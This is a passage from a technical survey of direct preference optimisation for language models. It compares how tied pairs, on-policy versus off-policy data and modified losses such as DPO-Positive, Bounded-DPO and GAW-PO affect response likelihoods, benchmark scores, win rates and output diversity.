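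They then trained on the clear pairs, with or without the tied pairs, at many values of $\beta$. They also tried two losses that treat ties as ties, one based on the Rao-Kupper model and the other on a similar model that Davidson published in 1970. The table gives the best score for each method, leaving out one Chinese-to-English run that raised BLEURT by producing long, repetitive translations. The summarisation column gives the win rate against 256 human-written summaries, as judged by a reward model.

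| Training | Chinese–English (BLEURT) | French–English (BLEURT) | Summaries (win rate, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 61.6 | 74.8 | 37.5 |
| DPO, clear pairs | 67.1 | 76.5 | 71.5 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 76.4 | 69.5 |
| Rao-Kupper loss, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 76.6 | 68.0 |
| Davidson loss, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 76.6 | 71.5 |

Adding ties to DPO's training data slightly lowered its best score on all three tasks. With 256 summaries, a difference of two percentage points is within sampling error. The case for the tie-aware losses is stronger when $\beta$ is fixed. At $\beta = 0.3$, DPO won 63.7 per cent of summary comparisons without ties and 58.6 per cent with them, while the tie-aware losses won 68.0 and 68.8 per cent.

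The difference lies in how each loss treats the margin of a tied pair. Write $d = \beta m$ for the scaled margin. DPO always pushes $d$ up, with strength $\sigma(-d)$, whichever of two equal responses happened to get the label. The Rao-Kupper loss, with the constant $\nu = 3$, pushes a tied pair with strength

$$\sigma(\log 3 - d) - \sigma(\log 3 + d)$$

which is zero when $d = 0$. At $d = 2$ it is −0.67, a strong pull back towards zero, whereas DPO still pushes upwards with strength 0.12.

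It is less clear that ties hurt DPO by over-penalising good responses. Including ties in the training data usually lowered the KL divergence from the reference model, for example from 44 to 13 on Chinese-to-English translation with $\beta = 0.7$. The model changed less, which looks more like a diluted training signal than like damage. In a control experiment on summaries, Chen and colleagues swapped the labels of all the tied pairs, and the win rate was 60.9 per cent instead of 58.6, so the direction of those labels evidently mattered little.

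Even when ties are left out of the training data, DPO can strongly favour one of two similarly good responses that were never compared in training. On unseen Chinese-to-English ties, a DPO model trained only on clear pairs with $\beta = 1$ had an average margin of 0.4 but a standard deviation of 7.9. A margin of 7.9 means that the ratio between the two translations' probabilities has changed by a factor of about 2,700. Adding ties reduced the standard deviation to 2.7, and the Rao-Kupper loss reduced it to 1.7. However, the ties were based on BLEURT scores, not on human judgements that both translations were acceptable.

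### On-policy and off-policy pairs

Theorists who attribute the damage to squeezing expect off-policy rejected responses to cause more of it, because the model already assigns them low probability. Yan and colleagues tested the four combinations of on-policy and off-policy chosen and rejected responses on Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters. For on-policy data, the model generated eight solutions to each problem in MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. For off-policy data, the chosen response was the dataset's own solution and the rejected one came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. The table gives the share of answers to which GPT-4 awarded full marks, averaged over two mathematics tests.

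| Chosen | Rejected | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | No preference training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Fully on-policy pairs did best in both models, and the log-probability of their rejected responses fell most slowly. In the smaller model, off-policy rejected responses left performance below the starting point, as the theory predicts. In the larger model they did not, and fully off-policy pairs came second. The 13B result also cannot be attributed entirely to the theory, because worked solutions from a dataset differ from a model's answers in style and length as well as in probability.

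He and colleagues found a different order in general instruction-following. They compared mixtures of response sources with the same distribution of score gaps. Pairing one on-policy response with one off-policy response worked best, beating purely off-policy pairs by 1.38 points and purely on-policy pairs by 2.56. Their off-policy responses came from a pool of models, several of which scored higher than the model being trained. By contrast, about 80 per cent of the off-policy chosen responses used by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues came from models weaker than the one being trained. Differences in the quality of the off-policy responses may therefore explain some of the disagreement about on-policy data.

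He and colleagues then kept the half-and-half mixture but made a response's source determine whether it was chosen or rejected. The average over three benchmarks was 29.39 with mixed roles. It fell to 23.37 when every chosen response was on-policy and every rejected one off-policy, and to 15.88 with the roles reversed, about a point below the model's average before preference training. They suggest that a model can exploit superficial features of the source when the responses on one side of every pair come from the same source, which could explain why both arrangements did badly. They attribute the much larger drop in the reversed arrangement to DPO's systematic suppression of the model's own outputs.

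Of the results in these ablations, this one looks most like over-penalisation. It resembles the failure of GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers in the CLAIR study, where every chosen response also came from another model and every rejected one from the model in training. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used the same fresh answers for supervised fine-tuning, without any rejected responses, accuracy at the best checkpoint rose by 2.45 points on the June questions, whereas training on the pairs had lowered it by 5.00. The chosen responses were therefore not bad in themselves. CLAIR divides the sources in the same way, but its chosen responses are revisions of the rejected ones and keep most of their wording, which leaves less for DPO to suppress.

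Yet rejecting a model's own answers is not always harmful. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* started from the same model that He and colleagues had used, kept high-quality chosen responses fixed, and drew new rejected responses from the current model during training. On UltraFeedback prompts, the win rate reached 37.6 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses.

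The paper's theory gives a likely reason. When $\beta$ is small, the weight on each pair stays near one half, so the average push on the rejected side is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Lowering the probability of random samples from the current model has no net effect on average, because the model samples responses in exact proportion to their probability. Training is then approximately supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a small penalty for moving away from the reference model. The effects no longer cancel if the rejected samples are selected for low scores, or if they come from an old version of the model and training keeps reusing them. The reversed pairs used by He and colleagues had both properties.

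The proportion of such pairs probably also matters. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports that mixing in 10 per cent on-policy data, with rejected responses sampled from the model, raised the win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 per cent when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 per cent when they were poor.

### What these experiments can isolate

A data ablation can show that one rule for selecting pairs produces a better model than another under the same loss, but attributing the difference to a single property of the pairs is much harder. Any two of chosen quality, rejected quality and the gap between them determine the third, so none of them can change alone. A selection rule can also change the prompts, the lengths of the responses and the models that wrote them. He and colleagues repeated key experiments with other prompts and another scoring model and got consistent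 results, which makes it less likely that the findings are specific to one dataset but does not remove these confounds.

Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to which responses lost probability. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked benchmark scores alongside the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, which they measured on 100 unseen pairs of each type. They describe the probability curves for CLAIR and for fresh GPT-4 Turbo answers as very similar, although the benchmark results were completely different. The probabilities of chosen and rejected responses can therefore move in similar ways whether the model's answers get better or worse.

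A more direct test would train every model on the same prompts and chosen responses, and vary only whether people find the rejected responses acceptable, with their length and source matched. Researchers would then sample new answers from each model and ask people which ones are acceptable. The swaps in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* come closest to this design, but they rely on a reward model's scores and do not test whether good answers outside the pairs became rarer.

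## Ablations of the loss and results for other methods

If DPO does harm by making good responses less likely, a loss that prevents this should produce a better model from the same preference pairs. Several modified losses do keep the probability of chosen responses from falling. Their effect on generated text is smaller and less consistent, and only some experiments test whether the benefit comes from the part of the loss that prevents the fall.

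Most of these losses can be written in terms of $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$, the changes in the log-probability of the chosen and the rejected response relative to the reference model. The margin is $m = \Delta^+ - \Delta^-$, and the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta^+ - \Delta^-))$.

### Supporting the chosen response

The simplest remedy adds the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response, with a weight $\alpha$:

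$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta^+ - \Delta^-)\big) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

*Rethinking DPO* points out that the added term easily outweighs the DPO term. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the upward push on the chosen response starts with a weight of 1.05 and the downward push on the rejected one with a weight of 0.05, which shrinks further as the margin grows. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1 per cent of UltraFeedback. DPO alone lowered the probability of both responses. With the added term, the probability of the chosen response approached 100 per cent and that of the rejected one approached zero, and the model moved far from the reference model.

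DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, intervenes only when the chosen response drops below its reference probability:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta^+ - \Delta^- - \lambda\max(0, -\Delta^+))\big)$$

While $\Delta^+$ is negative, the expression multiplied by $\beta$ equals $(1+\lambda)\Delta^+ - \Delta^-$, so the loss pushes the chosen response up $1+\lambda$ times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. When the chosen response is more probable than under the reference model, the loss is the same as the DPO loss. In the same Qwen run, DPO-Positive raised the probability of the chosen response, lowered that of the rejected one and kept the model close to the reference model. But it does not control which responses gain the probability that the rejected response loses. In a toy task with four responses to each prompt, two of them unlisted, the chosen response to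 one prompt ended with almost the same probability as it started with, and some unlisted responses gained probability.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the rejected term instead, multiplying it by a number $f$ below one:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta^+ - f\,\Delta^-)\big)$$

They show that one training step with this loss leaves the chosen response more likely than a DPO step would, by an amount proportional to

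$$(1-f)\;\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

The inner product is positive when the same change in the parameters makes both responses more likely. In that case, lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one. Yang and colleagues computed the inner product for the UltraFeedback test pairs, using a Llama-3-8B model before preference training, and found it positive for 71.4 per cent of them. This is direct evidence of the spillover that the similarity theory describes. But in more than a quarter of pairs, lowering the probability of the rejected response should make the chosen one more likely.

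The drawback of a lower $f$ is a smaller margin. As Yang and colleagues reduced $f$, the chosen responses became more likely but preference accuracy fell. The table lists scores on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions whose answers a model judge marks out of ten. Before preference training, Llama-3-8B scored 5.64 and Qwen2-7B scored 5.88.

| $f$ | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.118 | 6.150 |
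| 0.7 | 6.500 | 6.581 |
| 0.8 | 6.731 | 6.869 |
| 0.9 | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| 0.95 | 6.444 | 6.875 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.513 | 6.875 |

At $f = 0.5$, the setting that favours the chosen response most, both models did worse than with DPO. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings, including schedules that change $f$ during training. Seven beat DPO on Llama, by at most 0.23 points, and three beat it on Qwen, by at most 0.17 points. The best of 16 noisy scores would probably beat DPO slightly even if $f$ made no difference.

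At $f = 0.95$, DPO-Shift made chosen responses more likely than DPO did without clearly improving quality. On held-out chosen responses, the DPO model had a perplexity of 19.0 and the DPO-Shift model one of 4.5, which correspond to average (geometric mean) token probabilities of 5 and 22 per cent. But neither Llama nor Qwen scored higher on MT-Bench with DPO-Shift than with DPO. DPO-Shift did do better in a separate win-rate test when $f$ was close to one. However, the judge in that test was given the dataset's reference answer and told to consider closeness to it as well as quality, which helps a model that keeps chosen responses likely.

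Im and colleagues protect the combined probability of the pair. Their method, N-DPO, normalises the DPO loss for length and adds the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)^2$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. In the four-response example, if each response is a single token, A and B together go from 0.55 to 0.11 in outcome one and to 0.66 in outcome two. The penalties are $2.59\lambda$ and $0.03\lambda$, so this loss separates two models that DPO cannot tell apart. On UltraFeedback, the chosen responses kept roughly their starting likelihood. Im and colleagues report relative gains of over 20 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and over 9 per cent on general benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Those are final scores for two changes at once,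 the length normalisation and the penalty.

Their analysis of individual tokens helps explain how a model can improve while its chosen responses become less likely. Under DPO, the log-probability of most tokens changed by less than 2.5, but the largest fall in each response was typically around 10, which makes that token about 22,000 times less likely. A few tokens therefore account for much of the fall in a response's probability, and N-DPO mainly reduces these large falls.

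Guo and colleagues' restraining term applies to all responses. To make it practical, they treat the unlisted responses as a single item, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the listed ones. At the optimum, the listed responses have the same probabilities as under the full term.

### Limiting the push on the rejected response

Bounded-DPO, the method that *Rethinking DPO* proposes, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities. In the notation used here, that gives

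$$L = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(\Delta^+ - \log(\lambda e^{\Delta^-} + 1 - \lambda)\big)\Big)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is DPO. With a smaller $\lambda$, the rejected term cannot go below $\log(1-\lambda)$, so driving the rejected response's probability to zero reduces the loss by only a limited amount. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, the chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ times its reference probability. Under this condition, with $\lambda = 0.5$, response A in the four-response example could fall from 0.30 to 0.15 but not to 0.10. Outcome one, where it falls to 0.10, has a Bounded-DPO loss of 0.716, above the starting value of 0.693, and outcome two has a loss of 0.636. The guarantee covers a single pair. Training on a dataset lowers the average loss, but the loss on some pairs can rise.

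For long responses the limit takes hold almost at once. The push on the rejected response, relative to the push on the chosen one, is

$$\frac{\lambda e^{\Delta^-}}{\lambda e^{\Delta^-} + 1 - \lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, this has dropped to 1 per cent once the rejected response is 100 times less likely than at the start. A 100-token response reaches that point when its token probabilities have fallen by less than 5 per cent on average. From then on, Bounded-DPO is close to supervised training on the chosen response, with a weight that gradually fades.

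In the 100-epoch Qwen run, Bounded-DPO raised the probability of the chosen response, lowered that of the rejected one and stayed near the reference model, much as DPO-Positive did. The next table compares scores on the instruction-following test IFEval and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
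| DPO with added likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO scores highest in every column and beat DPO at every value of $\lambda$ that the researchers tried. $\lambda$ controls only how firmly the loss limits the rejected term, so varying it is a real ablation. But the differences are small, and each score comes from one training run. IFEval has 541 instructions, so sampling error alone is close to two points for the small model. The added likelihood term and DPO-Positive, which also kept the probability of chosen responses from falling in the Qwen run, each did slightly worse than DPO in one column.

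*Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the push only when a rejected response is already unlikely. Its loss, Gate-DPO, has the same form as DPO-Shift's, but each pair has its own coefficient, which changes during training:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta^+ - g\,\Delta^-)\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities under the current model. At $s = 0.2$, the gate $g$ is 0.99 and the loss is nearly identical to DPO's, while at $s = 0.05$, $g$ is 0.08. The gate also prolongs the useful upward push on the chosen response's probability, because the weakened rejected term adds less to the margin and the loss takes longer to level off.

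The table shows the changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M after training on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. Cal-DPO is a 2024 variant that pulls the model's implied rewards towards fixed targets, and Gate-IPO applies the gate to the IPO loss.

| Loss | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated responses | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 | 14.45 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.40 | −25.07 | 14.81 |
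| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 | 8.48 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 | 7.77 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 | 8.48 |
| Gate-IPO | +0.96 | −6.46 | −1.46 | 7.43 |

IPO and Gate-DPO reached exactly the same margin, but unrelated responses lost over five times as much log-probability under IPO. This measured result matches what the four-response example shows by arithmetic. It is less clear that the smaller fall under Gate-DPO is an improvement, because an unrelated text is not an acceptable answer to the prompt. Its fall indicates how far training disturbed the distribution, not how many good answers training removed.

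DPO-Shift barely helped in this comparison, unlike in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, who trained larger models for one epoch instead of five or six. Extending the supervised stage before DPO, as Ren and Sutherland had proposed, did not help either, and the log-probability of the chosen responses still fell by 12.2. The effect also varied between models. On the same dataset, DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, so model size alone does not explain the difference. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's chosen responses became more likely under ordinary DPO.

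*Gradient-Gated DPO* compares gated and ungated versions of four losses on 30 prompts, using Pythia-410M and LLaMA-7B, with two GPT models as judges. The gated version won between 52.0 and 68.7 per cent of the time in all 32 comparisons. With only 30 prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about nine percentage points, and the comparisons share prompts and models, so they aren't independent. If the LLaMA-7B gains are real, they can't come from repairing a fall in the probability of chosen responses, because DPO had caused almost no such fall in that model.

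Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, go further and push rejected tokens back up when they become unlikely. Their loss has a supervised term for the chosen response, a margin term that switches off at a target, and a stabilising term averaged over the tokens $t$ of the rejected response:

$$\lambda_l\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in y^-}\Big[\text{softplus}\big(-\log\pi_\theta(t) - 1.25\big)^{2.5}\Big], \qquad \text{softplus}(z) = \log(1+e^z)$$

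Before weighting, a token with a probability of 0.29 contributes 0.4 to the term weighted by $\lambda_l$, and one with a probability of 0.01 contributes 21. Afanasyev and Iov removed the parts of the loss one at a time when training Gemma3-4B on UltraFeedback.

| Training | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 4.71 | 7.6 |
| DPO | 5.15 | 11.8 |
| SLIME | 6.15 | 13.1 |
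| SLIME without support for the chosen response | 5.21 | 11.1 |
| SLIME without the stabilising term | 5.74 | 12.1 |
| SLIME without the soft margin | 5.80 | 11.2 |
| SLIME without the hard margin | 5.90 | 12.4 |

Most of the advantage over DPO on MT-Bench disappears without the support for the chosen response. The evidence for protecting rejected tokens is weaker. Removing the stabilising term lowered the score by 0.41 points, but keeping it and changing the exponent from 2.5 to 3 lowered the score by 0.49, and an exponent of 1 lowered it by 0.45. Scores were therefore higher with the term than without it only at some exponents, in experiments with a single random seed. The Arena-Hard differences are about as large as the margins of error. Afanasyev and Iov report no likelihoods, so the ablation links the parts of the loss to scores without showing whether they made the responses more or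 less likely.

### Penalising only part of a rejected response

A rejected response is rarely entirely wrong. In a mathematical solution with one error, the steps before the error may be correct, but DPO lowers their probability along with the rest. Step-DPO (Lai et al., 2024) avoids penalising these steps by treating them as shared context and contrasting a correct next step with the first incorrect one. A person or a strong model must locate each error, and the model being trained must generate new continuations.

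Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, decide which tokens to spare by comparing gradients. With $\Delta^-_t$ for the change in log-probability of the rejected response's token number $t$, the loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(\Delta^+ - \textstyle\sum_t w_t\,\Delta^-_t\big)\Big), \qquad w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

The score $s_t$ is the larger of two inner products of the gradient of the token's log-probability, one with the gradient for the paired chosen response and the other with the average gradient for all chosen responses in the dataset. This is nearly the same quantity as in the DPO-Shift analysis, but for one token at a time. When the score is high, lowering the token's probability would also lower the probability of chosen responses, so the token gets a small weight. In one rejected answer that labels two oxides acidic, the token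 "acid" has a low weight for the oxide that is acidic and a high weight for the one that isn't.

The fraction inside the sigmoid lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. GAW-PO therefore weakens the penalty on every rejected token and also shifts it from some tokens to others. An evaluation has to separate these two effects.

Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs and report an average score across 11 benchmarks of 41.99 for GAW-PO, 41.02 for DPO and 39.86 before preference training. This headline comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because GAW-PO's learning rate was five times as high as DPO's. When they gave both methods the same learning rate and varied $\beta$, the two behaved similarly at the higher values. They differed greatly only at low $\beta$, where the objective lowers the probability of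 rejected responses the most. DPO did best at about $\beta = 0.02$ and lost almost all its performance at 0.002, GAW-PO's best setting.

At $\beta = 0.002$ they also ran two controls. One gave every rejected token the same weight, 0.489, the average of the GAW-PO weights. The other drew each token's weight at random between 0 and 1. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs. HumanEval+ is a programming test and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

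| Weights | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.82 | 75.35 | 67.79 |
| Same for every token | 45.73 | 62.40 | 64.96 |
| Random | 44.46 | 53.88 | 63.96 |

Weakening the penalty on all tokens was enough to prevent most of DPO's collapse. Choosing which tokens to penalise added another 2.1 points on average and 13 on HumanEval+, but almost nothing on the mathematics benchmarks. Of the results for modified losses, this is the clearest evidence that it matters which parts of a rejected response lose probability, because the controls keep the average weight the same. However, the training was very aggressive, and Dutulescu and colleagues measured benchmark scores, not the likelihood of acceptable responses. Good code may share much of its structure with bad code, which would explain why programming scores rose so much.

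The equal-weight control is the same loss as DPO-Shift with $f = 0.489$. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, a value of 0.5 gave the worst scores, whereas here a similar value rescued the model. The right amount of weakening for the rejected term seems to depend on how strongly the rest of the training changes the model, and no fixed value suits every run.

Choosing tokens well is also difficult. Dutulescu and colleagues tested three other methods that weight tokens. TIS-DPO, which estimates each token's importance from two contrasting models, averaged 41.34. The other two scored below DPO: TI-DPO, which uses the size of a gradient but not its direction, averaged 40.91, and AAO, which looks for matching tokens in the chosen response, averaged 40.52. Computing the GAW-PO weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run, although many runs can use the same weights.

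### When more suppression helps

If pushing down acceptable text were harmful in general, penalising yet another plausible response should make matters worse. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, does exactly this and reports higher win rates. For each prompt, the method takes the reference model's own greedy answer $y_g$, the one it writes by picking the most likely token at every step, and adds a penalty on its likelihood:

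$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\ \log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\big)\; L_{\text{pen}}(y_g)$$

The penalty $L_{\text{pen}}$ grows with the average log-probability of the greedy answer's tokens. It is multiplied by a factor that is zero unless the model still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Training treats this factor as a constant. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

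| Loss | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.84 | 66.90 |
| SimPO | 44.01 | 73.08 |
| DPO with greedy-answer penalty | 46.35 | 78.22 |

Sun chose the penalty's settings by their AlpacaEval scores, so the figures are somewhat inflated. On Llama, the fifth-best setting scored 43.52, below SimPO but above DPO. The form of the penalty also mattered, as one that acts on each token separately scored 41.36, slightly worse than DPO alone.

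The result conflicts with the idea that lowering the probability of a decent answer must do damage, but it is compatible with the squeezing theory. Squeezing moves probability to the most likely output, which the greedy answer approximates. In the earlier four-token example, lowering the probability of the most likely output made all the others more likely. Penalising the greedy answer may therefore return probability to alternatives that DPO had made less likely. This is a conjecture, because Sun tracked no likelihoods, and it does not establish when a greedy answer is acceptable and worth preserving.

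D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found a case in which it helps to lower the chosen response deliberately. Their anchored preference optimisation (APO) has two main versions. With $r^+ = \beta\Delta^+$ and $r^- = \beta\Delta^-$, the losses are

$$L_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r^+) + \sigma(r^-), \qquad L_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r^+) - \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

APO-zero makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. APO-down makes both less likely, but lowers the rejected one more. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each loss on the four datasets from their data ablation. They also used supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses and a version of KTO for paired responses. The table shows the change in accuracy on the June 2024 questions of MixEval-Hard at the best of 18 checkpoints.

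| Training pairs | DPO | Paired KTO | APO-zero | APO-down | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers | +1.10 | −1.00 | +0.80 | +2.70 | −1.95 |
| The model's own answers | +4.00 | +2.45 | +4.65 | +3.65 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revisions (CLAIR) | +0.55 | +2.15 | +7.65 | −1.05 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers | −5.00 | −1.20 | −1.70 | −6.50 | +2.45 |

APO-down did best on other models' answers, where most of the chosen responses came from weaker models. On CLAIR pairs, where the chosen responses were better than the model's own, APO-zero was far ahead and APO-down made the model worse. With the August questions, the winner on each of the first three datasets was unchanged. Only the loss differs within a row, so the comparison isolates the effect of the direction in which the loss pushes the chosen response's likelihood. The results suggest that lowering this likelihood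 helps or harms depending on whether the model can already produce a better response.

On held-out pairs, DPO first behaved like APO-zero and later like APO-down. DPO results measured early in training might therefore differ from those measured at the end of a long run.

### Is the effect special to DPO?

The falls in probability also occur under losses other than DPO's, but their size depends heavily on the loss. In the Pythia-410M experiment, the probabilities of chosen and unrelated responses fell far less under IPO than under DPO, probably because IPO aims at a finite margin. However, Razin and colleagues had earlier seen similar falls under both losses in their one-token experiments, so IPO does not always prevent them. A smaller fall also does not reliably produce a better model. In the GAW-PO comparison, which used another model and dataset, IPO averaged 40.66, slightly below DPO's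 41.02 at the same learning rate.

KTO averaged 40.29 in that comparison, at half DPO's learning rate, and SimPO averaged 40.63. The paired KTO results in the table above are more informative because they include the fresh GPT-4 Turbo answers on which DPO did so badly. On the June questions, KTO lowered accuracy by 1.20 points, compared with 5.00 for DPO. On the August questions, KTO raised accuracy by 2.25 points, while DPO lowered it by 3.10. But supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses beat all four preference losses on both sets of questions. Whatever goes wrong with those pairs therefore affects several methods that use rejected responses, and DPO is among those it affects most.

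The evidence on SimPO is inconsistent. In Sun's experiments, it beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.2 points on Llama and 6.2 on Gemma. In Afanasyev and Iov's, it lowered Gemma3-4B's Arena-Hard score from 7.6 before preference training to 0.7, and Qwen3-4B's from 32.1 to 25.8. They attribute such failures to a loss of probability for the chosen responses, but they did not measure it. They also used the same settings for all three models, so poor tuning is another possible cause. Im and colleagues did track likelihoods. Adding their penalty to SimPO made the rejected responses much less likely and barely changed the likelihood of the chosen ones. With DPO, the penalty mainly kept the chosen responses' likelihood up.

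None of these comparisons includes GRPO. GRPO penalises the model's own recent samples, which are usually fairly likely, so squeezing should be milder than with off-policy pairs. But a wrong solution can still share correct steps with a right one, which is a reason to expect spillover in GRPO too. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2026) developed NTHR for this case. According to Dutulescu and colleagues, it reduces GRPO's penalty on tokens of incorrect responses by estimating how their gradients interact, using the model's hidden states and prediction errors. Dutulescu and colleagues plan to extend their own weights to GRPO because low-reward samples may still contain useful reasoning. Measuring over-penalisation in GRPO would require tracking correct solutions that the model did not sample, and checking whether other correct solutions took their place.

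## What generated outputs show: win rates, diversity and refusals

A fall in the probability of a chosen response matters to users only if it changes what the model writes. In general instruction-following, generated answers often improve even as the chosen responses become less likely. In safety training and counselling, researchers have found cases where DPO made the generated text worse in a specific way, although they relied mostly on other models to judge the text.

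### What each measure can detect

Preference training can lower the probability of a rejected response that is acceptable, of the chosen response, or of acceptable responses that are not in any preference pair. Most measures can directly detect at most one of these drops.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen response | A fall in the chosen response | Where the lost probability goes |
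| Margin | None of the three falls | Whether either response became more or less likely |
| Preference accuracy | None of the three falls | How often the model would write either response |
| Win rate | Any of the three, but only if average quality drops | The loss of good answers when better ones replace them |
| Output diversity | A loss of unlisted responses, if the remaining outputs are more alike | Whether the lost responses were good |
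| Refusal rate | A fall in refusals, or in attempts to answer, as a whole group | Differences in quality within each group |
| Human acceptance of sampled answers | A fall in the total probability of acceptable responses | Which acceptable responses became rarer |

The share of sampled answers that people accept comes closest to measuring over-penalisation, because it estimates the total probability of acceptable answers. It would not show a shift from excellent answers to adequate ones, but a win rate could.

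In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue formally for evaluating models by win rate rather than by the loss or preference accuracy. They set two conditions for any evaluation based on comparisons. First, if a model has only one possible output, its score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers that output to the baseline's. Second, if it has many, each must count in proportion to how often the model produces it. They prove that only win rate, or a version of it that first rescales the judge's preference probabilities, meets both. Preference accuracy fails the second because it gives full weight to pairs of texts that the model might almost never write.

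They also show that lowering the DPO loss does not necessarily raise the win rate, even if the model trains on fresh samples throughout, because the loss on each pair would still depend on the model's own probabilities as well as the judge's preference. Their proof in favour of win rate covers only conclusions that comparisons between answers can support, and such comparisons cannot establish how many answers people would accept.

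### Why a win rate can rise while acceptable answers vanish

The second of these conditions makes win rate an average. If a model draws a share $a$ of its answers from one distribution $\pi_1$ and the remaining share $b$ from another, $\pi_2$, its win rate $W$ against a fixed baseline is

$$W(a\,\pi_1 + b\,\pi_2) = a\,W(\pi_1) + b\,W(\pi_2), \qquad a + b = 1$$

A model that mixes two answers cannot have a higher win rate than one that always gives the better answer. Win rate is therefore highest when a model always gives the answer that wins most often, and keeping other good answers available does not raise it.

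In the earlier four-response example, A wins 85 per cent of comparisons with the reference model, B and C win 45 per cent each, and D wins 10 per cent. If training raises A's probability to 0.70 and D's to 0.30 and eliminates B and C, the win rate is $0.70 \times 0.85 + 0.30 \times 0.10$, or 62.5 per cent, up from 50 per cent for the reference model against itself. But the total probability of acceptable answers has fallen from 0.80 to 0.70, and the bad answer is one and a half times as common. The win rate can rise despite this over-penalisation because the judge also gives credit for replacing a good answer with a better one, and here that gain outweighs the loss from the extra bad answers.

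A model can have a very high win rate even after losing much of its variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 stories for each creative-writing prompt from 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. They used the Vendi score, which counts near-duplicates as one, to estimate the effective number of different stories among the 16. The estimate was 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for the fully trained models, which still won over 97 per cent of comparisons with the base model. A base model is easy to beat, however, because it has not learned to follow instructions. The result also does not show how much of the loss DPO caused, since DPO was only one of three training stages.

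Quality scores have the same limitation. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) compares 16 stories from a DPO model with 16 from a variant trained for diversity, all written for the same title. The variant's stories used almost twice as many different words, but a reward model gave the two sets similar average scores.

### When a higher likelihood does not help

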